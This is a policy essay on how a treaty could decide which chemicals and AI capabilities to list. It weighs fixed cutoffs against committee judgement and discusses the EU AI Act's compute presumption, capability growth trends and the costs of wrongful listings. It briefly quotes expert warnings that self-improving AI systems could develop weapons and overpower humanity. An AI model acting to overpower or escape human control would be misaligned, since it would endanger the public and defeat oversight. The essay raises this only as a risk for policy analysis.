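Under Annex D, a chemical whose half-lives fall below the cutoffs can still pass the persistence test if the committee finds it "otherwise sufficiently persistent". The test has no clause that lets the committee excuse a chemical whose half-life is above a cutoff, so this judgement can only add chemicals to the list.

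In the example of 10,000 substances, the strict cutoff listed 60 of the 100 hazards and about 50 harmless substances. Suppose governments nominate 100 substances from below the cutoff, 20 of them hazardous, and the committee accepts 90% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the others. The list gains 18 hazards and eight harmless substances. Another 20 hazards below the cutoff stay off the list because nobody nominated them.

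Nominating a chemical takes work. The Stockholm Convention asks the proposing government to explain why the chemical is a concern and why it needs global control. Where possible, the government should also compare the chemical's toxicity with the levels that result from long-range transport. It may use expertise from any source, so a small country could submit a dossier that a foreign university prepared. But a chemical that no researcher has studied is unlikely to be nominated.

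Annex D also combines numbers and judgement in less obvious ways. Log Kow counts only when there are no measurements from aquatic species, so a chemical with a log Kow of 6 and a measured bioconcentration factor of 3,000 fails the numerical part of the bioaccumulation test. For long-range transport, the committee may rely on computer models, but a chemical that travels mainly by air should then have a half-life in air of more than two days, which limits the committee's discretion. The committee doesn't need to apply this threshold if it has monitoring data from places far from any source, which are a separate way to pass the test.

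An open-ended alternative stops working if the committee accepts nearly every nomination, because producers can then learn very little from the half-life figures. If it accepts almost none, the treaty has an ordinary cutoff. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer considers the related possibility that officials in one legal system come to treat rigid and vague provisions alike. American law on insider trading has one provision with figures such as six months and 10%, and another that prohibits any "device or artifice to defraud". If judges relax the figures and develop firm rules from the vague phrase, the two provisions may end up about equally rigid. Schauer hopes this doesn't happen, because drafters would then have little reason to choose one form over the other.

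### Letting the developer rebut a presumption

The European Union's AI Act uses a presumptive rule. It regulates general-purpose models most heavily if they have "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act classifies such a model as posing "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

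The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the cutoff if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, these include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, how well the model scales, and what tools it can use. This part of the test is a standard, because Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria. A treaty on dangerous capabilities would probably leave out the number of users, because a model that can design a weapon is dangerous even if it has only one user.

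Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion or of learning that it will. The notification may include arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough supported, and the model then keeps its classification.

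The more strongly the cutoff indicates a hazard, the stronger the developer's evidence to the contrary should be. In the 10,000-substance example, the loose cutoff flagged 90 hazards and 495 harmless substances, so the odds that a flagged substance is hazardous are 2 to 11. If a missed hazard is 20 times as bad as a wrongful listing, the regulator should exempt a substance only when the odds fall below 1 to 20. That takes evidence about 3.6 times as likely for a harmless substance as for a hazardous one. If a missed hazard is only five times as bad, the regulator shouldn't presume from the cutoff alone that a flagged substance is hazardous.

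A developer can rebut the presumption if the cutoff catches a model it shouldn't, and the Commission can designate a model the cutoff misses, but developers have much more reason to seek the first correction than the second. They must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute, but below 10^25 operations no presumption applies and they have to judge their own models. A company that wants to avoid the extra duties is unlikely to look very hard for evidence that they apply. If the Commission designates its model, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

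The design also depends on a regulator that can assess technical claims from companies that know their models far better than it does. A large developer can afford to prepare a better dossier than a small one with an equally harmless model. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

### How the EU presumption has worked so far

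The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, and says it could introduce additional thresholds. It says the purpose is to keep singling out the most advanced models. Like the purpose of SB 53, this would usually mean raising the number over time.

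The power to revise a number quickly does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had passed that threshold by 2025, so it no longer singles out just a few leaders.

The Commission has clarified how to count operations. Its guidelines confirm that developers may contest the classification, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. The guidelines also cover models made by distilling a larger model or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely). The compute used to decide whether such a model is general-purpose also includes the compute used for the original model. California's SB 53 leaves a similar question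 open.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It is not yet clear how strictly the Office will read "exceptionally" or how readily it will designate models below the cutoff. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders could compare that list with the models known to exceed 10^25 operations to see how many had obtained exemptions.

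### Whether one exception opens every case

Some legal theorists argue that a rule with exceptions doesn't constrain anyone. As Schauer recounts, Duncan Kennedy accepts that judges rarely set aside a clear rule, but argues that if they may ever do so, any case might deserve an exception. To find out whether it does, a judge must consider everything that could justify one, just as they would without a rule. If Kennedy is right, the cutoff would save the Commission no work on models above 10^25 operations, because it would have to review every one in full to find the few harmless ones.

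Schauer finds the logic compelling but thinks it misdescribes how judges behave, because they often follow rules whose results they dislike. In *United States v. Locke*, an obviously misdrafted statute required people to file papers "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal deadline, which a judge who weighed everything afresh would hardly have done.

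He explains such cases by saying that rules have presumptive force, meaning that a judge follows the rule unless there is a reason of "great strength" not to. The judge takes a "peek" at other considerations and investigates further only if something stands out. Judges therefore depart from a rule when its result is terrible but follow it when the result is only slightly wrong, which is the evidence that the rule constrains them.

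A critic objected that a judge applying a presumptive rule is really weighing everything and counting the value of having rules as one more consideration. Schauer replied that a judge who weighs everything can ignore a rule when the usual reasons for having one don't apply, while a judge applying a presumptive rule must still give it some weight.

Schauer offers the idea of a peek only tentatively, and it works better for some hazards than for others. A quick look at a dossier may show that a laboratory measured a chemical's half-life at the wrong temperature, but it won't show whether an AI model can help design a new weapon.

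Kaplow's comparison of costs suggests another reply, that an exception is expensive only when people use it. Suppose 30 models exceed the cutoff, a first look at each costs $10,000, and a full review costs $1 million. If only three developers have arguments that deserve a full review, the regulator spends $3.3 million, compared with $30 million for reviewing every model in full. But an exemption may be valuable enough for all 30 developers to submit long dossiers. If the regulator can't identify the weak ones on a first look, the saving disappears and Kennedy's objection holds.

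Publishing the reasons for each decision would help developers learn which arguments fail before they pay for a dossier. Kaplow describes precedent in much the same way. Article 52 requires a public list of models, but not published reasons for accepting or rejecting a rebuttal.

A regulator seems to need clearer authority to designate a model below the cutoff than to exempt one above it, and the AI Act expressly grants the authority to designate. Schauer observes that, similarly, an official who admits a guide dog to a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems to claim less power than one who extends the rule to bears and pigs. Schauer adds that this intuition depends on which mistakes by officials one considers worse. If missing a hazard is much worse than a wrongful listing, exemptions need closer supervision than designations.

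### Reviewing everything above a loose cutoff

A treaty can also use a loose cutoff as a filter and have an expert committee review and decide every case it flags, whether or not a producer asks for an exception. In the running example, the filter flags 585 of 10,000 candidates, including 90 of the 100 hazards. If the committee keeps 95% of those hazards and clears 90% of the other flagged candidates, the final list contains about 86 hazards and 50 harmless substances. About 63% of the list is then hazardous, compared with 15% before the review.

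The filter misses ten hazards, so even perfect reviewers would never see them. The reviewers wrongly clear only four or five more. To catch more of those ten, the drafters have to loosen the filter. If it passed 95% of hazards and 10% of harmless substances, the committee would review 1,085 candidates and list about 90 hazards and 99 harmless substances. Each additional hazard listed would require about 105 more reviews and add about ten harmless substances to the list.

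The drafters could instead keep the filter and let governments nominate candidates that fall below it, as under Annex D. This takes far fewer reviews, but it works only if somebody already suspects one of the ten.

### Choosing developers instead of models

For AI, a filter could select companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. It might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on computing or AI research. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such developers. American law often regulates financial and insurance companies this way because their risky products change quickly.

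One example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's cutoff of 10^26 operations. A spending threshold that covered OpenAI would have covered everything the company built, including o1-mini.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also show how hard it is to define training compute. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, someone has to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the compute that customers use might count as training. A model above the cutoff might also discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a second model below the cutoff. The law might cover the second model because of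 where its design came from, but it would then have to settle whether to cover a third model whose design the second one discovered. Drafters can answer all these questions, but two American states might answer them differently.

A spending threshold avoids many of these problems, though drafters would still have to decide how to treat subsidiaries and joint projects. It also lets regulators examine things that aren't properties of a model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation for now is to find out how large the risks are, and for that it makes sense to look at the whole company.

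Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is better suited to choosing whose work a committee should examine than to deciding what goes on a treaty's list. A list of companies would not tell anyone which capabilities to control. A small laboratory could also adapt a downloadable model while spending far too little to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws aimed at models and uses still have a role.

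A treaty could require a review if either the developer's spending or the model's compute exceeded a cutoff. This would miss only low-compute models from developers that spend little. In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, the heaviest duties apply only if both the model's compute and the developer's revenue are high. Requiring both reduces the burden on small companies but misses more hazards.

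### Listing first and confirming later

A committee that finished 20 reviews a year would take about 29 years to review 585 candidates, so the treaty also has to specify what producers may do in the meantime. One option is to list each candidate as soon as it passes the filter, and let the listing expire after a set period unless the conference confirms it. An official or a small technical body can make the first listing decision quickly.

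Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold for up to thirty days without the executive council's approval. OpenAI took a similar interim step when it restricted work on Astra 25 days before rating the model Critical.

Provisional listing can be worthwhile even when a candidate is probably harmless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chemical is hazardous. If it is hazardous, a year on the market does $50 million of damage. If it isn't, a year's listing costs $3 million. The expected cost of error is $2.7 million if governments list it for the year and $5 million if they don't. Listing could cost more than this if it bankrupts the producer, because the business may not reopen when the listing lapses.

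A provisional listing has to last long enough for the treaty's own procedure to finish. Six recent additions to the Stockholm Convention's list, from the short-chain paraffins to chlorpyrifos, each took more than two years to go from passing the screening to being listed. The quickest, UV-328, took about two years and four months, so a two-year provisional listing would have lapsed in every case before governments acted. A deadline might have hurried the committee, but the conference would still have met only every two years.

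If a listing lapses after a set time, the producer also has a reason to withhold data until then. If the listing continued until the committee cleared the chemical, the producer would want the review to finish quickly. Drafters could get part of this benefit by pausing the time limit while the committee waits for data it has requested from the producer.

If the conference could confirm a listing only by consensus, any one government could end it by objecting, which is how opponents have kept chrysotile off the Rotterdam Convention's list. Unlimited renewals would let a chemical stay listed for decades without anyone having to prove that it is hazardous. Allowing one renewal by majority vote would limit both problems.

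For AI, a provisional listing would be most useful before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could have a copy, and a later listing can't recall them.

### A number that moves on a schedule

Drafters can set a date for revising a cutoff, when a technical body usually chooses the new number. They can instead write a formula that changes the cutoff automatically, without another vote.

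A revision date is of little use unless the treaty also says what happens if the parties can't agree on a new number. If the old number stays in force, governments that prefer it can block the revision, and if it expires, governments that want no cutoff can do the same. The treaty could instead lower a compute cutoff by a factor of three each year unless a majority votes to stop it, so that governments that want to keep the old number have to win a majority.

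A formula could also set the cutoff from test results instead of a forecast. Suppose the cutoff is always one tenth of the least compute used to train any model that has passed a named test for a dangerous capability. If the first model to pass took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, the cutoff is 4 × 10^24. If a model trained with 10^25 operations passes a year later, the cutoff falls to 10^24. This formula ties the cutoff to the dangerous capability itself, regardless of how much the leading companies spend.

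The formula would fail if training became more than ten times as efficient between one model and the next, because the new model would fall below the cutoff and nobody would have to test it. Someone could also push the cutoff far too low by training a small, harmless model on the test's answers. The committee would need the power to reject suspicious results, so even this formula would require some judgement.

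Changing a cutoff's number does not help if the cutoff measures the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even a competent body that constantly updated a compute cutoff would struggle if developers got more of their improvements from new training methods or from running models for longer on each problem. The EU's power to add new benchmarks is therefore more useful than a power to change only the number, as long as the Commission uses it.

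### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Judgement can also come first and cutoffs later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin by requiring developers of advanced AI to follow broad principles, such as that their systems "should be safe and secure". Regulators and independent experts would closely watch how developers complied, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. For example, a later rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. A few requirements could be specific from the start.

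In Kaplow's terms, this means starting with standards and turning them into rules. Kaplow doubts that waiting is usually worthwhile, since a regulator can commission research at the outset. Schuett and colleagues have a reason to wait, because they assume that AI risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. If so, a study commissioned today might lead to a detailed rule that is wrong within a year.

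They make several other assumptions and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these don't hold. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and can cope with uncertain requirements, but have different incentives from the public. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for it. This last assumption is plausible, since finding a fault in a safety plan is easier than writing a good one, but it is hardly safe to rely on when the question is whether a model can help create a new weapon. Anthropic had full access to its own model and still found that question a close call.

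The proposal concerns how developers should behave, so it would need some changes to work as a listing criterion. A treaty could begin with the criterion "sufficiently dangerous" and require the committee to publish the test results behind each decision. Once several decisions had relied on the same test, the conference could adopt a score on that test as a presumptive cutoff. By then the committee would know the results of full reviews for models on either side of that score, whereas negotiators at the start could only guess them.

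The conference would need the power to adopt such a score by majority vote. If it needed consensus, as for changes to Annex D, one government could keep the treaty at its first stage. Drafters who plan to add cutoffs later should therefore specify in the original text how to adopt them, before anyone knows which developers a particular number would affect.

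## Which errors matter more for fast-moving AI capabilities?

Kaplow's theory supports arguments for both a cutoff and a standard for AI. Drafting a cutoff is worth the work when it can be used for many similar cases. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a new capability may raise questions that nobody has studied, so a standard seems to require less work. But a committee needs time to apply a standard, and developers may release several more models before the committee finishes.

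The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend as a first step would avoid this delay. A principle that AI systems "should be safe and secure" binds developers as soon as it becomes law, even if nobody has worked out exactly what it requires. But a listing criterion that uses the words "sufficiently dangerous" doesn't bind developers until a committee has applied it and the conference has voted.

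Governments listed chlorpyrifos about four years after its nomination. During those years they had no treaty duty to control it, just as if the committee had cleared it. Delay is therefore temporary under-inclusion, and any count of errors should include it along with the hazards that a committee or a cutoff misses permanently.

The number of cases may also grow. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In the earlier invented example of five developers, a standard cost $14.5 million less than a cutoff. With 30 developers and the same costs for each, the standard's extra costs would rise to $33 million, more than the cutoff's $20 million. That assumes all 30 raise the same question, which is doubtful when the capabilities are new.

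### How far AI can move between two conferences

The Stockholm Convention's conferences usually meet two years apart. METR (2026) reports that, in its original data, the length of task that the best models complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time, including those of Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, are about four months. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks at one conference, its successors at the next could handle tasks of about 11 hours at the slower rate or 64 hours at the faster one.

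The growth rate of AI capabilities is less uncertain than the task lengths used to measure them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that factor equals about five months of progress. A 10% error in the doubling time also matters over two years, because growth estimated at 64-fold could be anywhere from 44-fold to about 100-fold.

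The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in capability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models are already past this easier range, so some of their past growth may be a poor guide to the next two years.

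Measurement is also getting harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again reported that capabilities were improving fast and that the improvement was getting harder to measure.

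AI agents do much worse on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. If task length doubled every four months in both settings, agents would reach today's benchmark level on real work in under two years, so the gap alone wouldn't give a treaty much extra time. But Naam also finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

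Progress looks faster in OpenAI's own summary. *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. Both findings can be true if agents are gaining occasional successes faster than reliability. Occasional success may matter most for a treaty on hacking, because an attacker, unlike a business running payroll, can often try again after a failure.

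Progress may be speeding up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was helping to build successor systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figure: Anthropic's score on its internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, during which task length would grow by about half if it doubles every four months.

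Task length doesn't measure danger directly. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Task length is most relevant to hacking. If a certain attack takes an expert 40 hours and the best model handles ten-hour tasks, the model is two doublings away, which means eight months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower. If a conference has just ended, the model would get there before the next one in either case. For biological weapons, where a plan can fail in the laboratory, a longer time horizon in software is much weaker evidence of danger, and an agent that can do 64 hours of accounting poses no threat.

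### A fast cutoff against a slow committee

Imagine that 100 equally dangerous capabilities exist on the day a treaty takes effect, and that controlling them matters for 36 months. A cutoff catches 80 of them at once. A committee eventually lists 95, but only after a delay of d months. Counting one capability controlled for one month as one unit, the cutoff provides 80 × 36 = 2,880 units out of a possible 3,600. The committee does better if

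95(36 − d) > 2,880

which means a delay of less than 5.7 months. A committee that takes a year provides 2,280 units, about a fifth less than the cutoff. One that takes two years, still quicker than the recent Stockholm listings, provides only 1,140.

The limit depends on how long control remains useful. With these success rates, the committee can take about 16% of that time before its greater accuracy stops being worth the wait. For a chemical that would do damage for 50 years, that is nearly eight years, so a slow and careful committee may be sensible. If an AI capability will be available to everyone within a year, the committee has less than two months. Much of the disagreement about how to list AI capabilities may be about how long control remains useful.

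This comparison assumes that the cutoff never gets worse, but a compute cutoff would get worse as training became more efficient. The committee lists the capability itself, so its entries still apply however a developer trains the model.

| Share of dangerous capabilities the cutoff covers | Units of control over 36 months | Longest delay at which the committee does better |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 80% | 2,880 | 5.7 months |
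| Falls by one percentage point a month, to 44% | 2,232 | 12.5 months |
| Halves every two years, to 28% | 1,791 | 17.1 months |
| Halves every year, to 10% | 1,212 | 23.2 months |

Rapid change therefore hurts both standards and rules, because it shortens the time a committee can take to decide and makes the cutoff that would replace the committee go out of date. Revising the cutoff helps. If its coverage halves every year but a technical body restores it to 80% at the start of each year, the longest a committee can take before the cutoff becomes the better choice falls from 23 months to about 14.

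These figures leave out wrongful listings and are based on equal harm in every month. If only a few people can use a new capability at first and the harm doubles each year as it spreads, the early months matter less, and the limit in the first row rises from under six months to about 13 months. Delay also does less harm if developers restrict a model while experts assess it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

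### What a listing triggers

An entry on a treaty's list might require a developer to send a report, or it might forbid the developer from building the model. Under the earlier decision rule, governments should list a capability when the probability of a hazard exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a wrongful listing and M is the harm from a missed hazard. This threshold differs greatly between the two cases. If M is 50 units, the threshold depends only on F.

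| What listing requires | Cost when misapplied | List if the chance of a hazard exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 | 2% |
| Outside tests and stronger security | 10 | 17% |
| A ban | 30 | 37.5% |

A capability with a 10% chance of being hazardous should trigger a report but not a ban. Two experts who agree on that 10% could still disagree about whether to list the capability if one assumes that listing requires a report and the other assumes that it imposes a ban. A committee therefore can't set a sensible standard of evidence until the drafters specify what effect a listing will have.

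The table slightly favors reporting because it doesn't account for a report preventing less damage than a ban. If reporting averts a tenth of the damage, its M falls to 5 and its threshold rises to 17%. But reporting still needs weaker evidence than a ban as long as it averts more than about 3% of the damage.

On this reasoning, a ban should usually have a higher compute cutoff than a reporting duty, since larger models are more likely to be dangerous. Existing proposals do the opposite, since MIRI's ban starts far below the cutoff at which state laws require safety plans. For a ban that does 30 units of harm to be justified at a 2% chance of a hazard, a missed hazard would have to do 1,470 units of harm, not 50. MIRI's position is consistent with its belief that humanity could fail to survive a single mistake.

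### Harm that nobody can undo

One reason to fear missed hazards more is how bad they might be. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several recent warnings. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that if each generation of AI systems improves the next, the resulting systems could quickly develop new weapons and overpower humanity.

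According to Mother Jones, few people who worry about such risks expect a catastrophe within months. Most think in terms of a few years. Naam's data are a reason to doubt the short forecasts, though a treaty that takes two years to list anything would struggle with either timetable.

The decision rule is hard to apply when one of the possible losses is human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers whether governments should sign a proposed treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing, while governments that wrongly sign lose economic, medical, scientific and military benefits and may fall behind countries that stay out. Anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss will favour signing at any probability of extinction above zero. They would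 also have to list every capability with any connection to extinction, so the calculation could no longer help a committee choose between candidates.

M is easier to handle if the committee asks how much a particular listing would change the danger. If controlling one capability cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 of the people now alive, on average. That is a strong reason to accept a damaging false alarm, but not one that does unlimited damage. A listing that other countries ignored might reduce the risk by less.

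Another argument for early listing is that some releases can't be reversed. After a late listing, a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. If the weights have been published, the months before listing may matter more than all the months after it.

This changes the 36-month comparison. Suppose that in each month of delay, developers publish weights that put two of the 100 capabilities permanently beyond control, and that an immediate cutoff would have prevented this for the capabilities it covers. The committee must then finish in about 3.4 months, rather than 5.7, to do better than a cutoff that stays accurate.

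*Metis AI* (2026) describes how Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the choice open has a "quasi-option value" because it allows a response to new information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea in 1994 by comparing an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, which can be delayed but not undone.

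Suppose a developer can publish a model that is worth 10 units to the public if it is harmless and does 50 units of damage if it is dangerous. With a 10% chance of danger, publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units. Suppose also that another year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 8. The developer would then publish only if the model were harmless, for an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 units, so waiting is better even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

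Waiting a year adds 3.2 units here, even though the model is probably harmless and publishing it would be worthwhile on average. All of that gain comes from the tests. If nobody learned anything during the year, publishing at the end of it would be worth only 2.2 units, less than publishing at once. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for a provisional restriction while someone investigates, but a poor one while the case is only waiting in a queue.

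### What a wrongful listing can destroy

A wrongful listing also does harm, but this harm is easier to overlook because nobody reports on the medicine or software that a company didn't develop. Some of these losses may be very large. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. These are enthusiasts answering a hypothetical question, but a treaty that mistakenly banned such agents would still cause more than a minor inconvenience.

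*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that some AI policy proposals commit a "free lunch" fallacy by counting the harm that regulation prevents but not the harm it causes. It gives the example of Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI. According to the paper, no developer can fully meet these requirements, so providers will protect themselves by making chatbots refuse questions, and the public will lose useful answers. A vague listing such as "able to assist with dangerous biology" could have the same effect on medical research.

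Wrongful listings may also drive some members out of the treaty, since a government that suspects the committee of raising false alarms has an easy excuse to leave. It would be hard to keep the American government in a treaty that banned valuable models. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, several leading developers supported him, but President Trump and the head of Nvidia disagreed.

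When an important country leaves a treaty, every entry on its list becomes less effective. Suppose a treaty controls 20 capabilities and prevents 50 units of damage from each. If a country with a quarter of the relevant developers leaves, the treaty prevents 12.5 fewer units per entry, or 250 fewer in total. A new ban with a 10% chance of provoking this carries an expected loss of 25 units. That raises the harm from a wrongful ban from 30 units to 55. It also lowers the benefit of a correct ban from 50 to 25, because the country may leave over that one too. Governments should then adopt the ban only if the chance that the capability is hazardous exceeds 69%, compared with 37.5% if no country would leave.

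The countries most able to threaten a treaty by leaving it are those whose companies build the most dangerous models, so a committee that gave full weight to the threat would be most lenient where the hazard was greatest. Letting a country opt out of a single entry, as the Stockholm Convention does, may keep that country in the treaty. But if the only country with the capability opts out, the entry will have very little effect.

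Too many listings can also overwhelm the reviewers. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks each, and METR says it can't promise to cover every important model. If a committee started in 2027, reviewed 20 models a year, and had to examine every notable model above 10^26 operations, it would have a backlog of about 140 models in 2030, or seven years' work, based on the projection that Maldonado cites. A dangerous model could wait behind dozens of harmless ones, so a cutoff that covers too many models would eventually cause under-inclusion through delay.

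Finally, governments may find it hard to remove an entry, and the harm from a wrongful listing adds up every year it stays in place. If a mistaken reporting duty does one unit of harm a year and lasts 20 years, F is 20, and with M at 50 the threshold for listing rises from 2% to 29%. Delegates were uneasy about reopening the Stockholm Convention's entry for UV-328, which suggests that even small corrections can meet resistance.

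Still, governments can remove even a hard-to-remove entry if enough of them want to, whereas publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The difficulty is political, and drafters can reduce it by making removal as easy as listing.

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties include the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for proof of a threat before acting. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply this principle to AI. They argue that when a threat may be irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty cannot justify postponing preventive measures. They regard this as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life to conclude that governments already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists don't agree on its probability.

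Lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. The more practical problem for a listing committee is that the principle rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't settle whether a 1% chance of a hazard is enough to justify a ban, or whether a 10% chance is too low to require a report, so the committee would still have to compare the two errors.

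The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. Banning models that can find software flaws might keep them from criminals, but it would also stop defenders from using them to find the flaws first. If governments must avoid every action that could cause serious harm, they can neither allow such models nor ban them. Sunstein thinks people miss this contradiction because they focus on some risks, often vivid or unfamiliar ones, and neglect others.

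This objection is convincing against the strong version, but much less so against a weaker one that says only that uncertainty is no reason to delay. The weaker version is closer to what Druzin and colleagues defend. A regulator can accept that banning flaw-finding models has risks and still require developers to report what those models can do. Sunstein also makes an exception for catastrophic risks. If the worst outcome would be disastrous and nobody can estimate its probability, he thinks it can be reasonable to guard against that outcome first, while taking the costs of the precaution into account.

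Another reply is that weighing costs and benefits can support precaution. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for acting early on incomplete information, because one failure in a complex system can set off others. Where that is likely, the damage from a missed hazard includes the whole chain of failures, so even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favor early action. The result depends on whether a given capability could start such a chain, and not all capabilities could.

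In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about governments that ask for too much evidence, which they say leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. Industries have also used calls for evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. But some requests for another study may be sincere, and a developer wrongly accused of hiding a danger may have no other way to defend itself.

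Their proposed remedy fits a listing treaty well. They want the first regulations to help people identify and study AI risks, so that later decisions rest on better evidence. This is more urgent when AI advances quickly. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, observes that if AI helps build each new model sooner, developers have less time to check one model before it helps build the next.

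With the losses used above, a 10% chance that a capability is hazardous justifies a report. If the report contains evidence that is six times as likely to appear if the capability is hazardous as if it is harmless, the chance rises to 40%, which is enough for a ban. If the report is reassuring instead, the mistake has caused a loss of one unit rather than 30.
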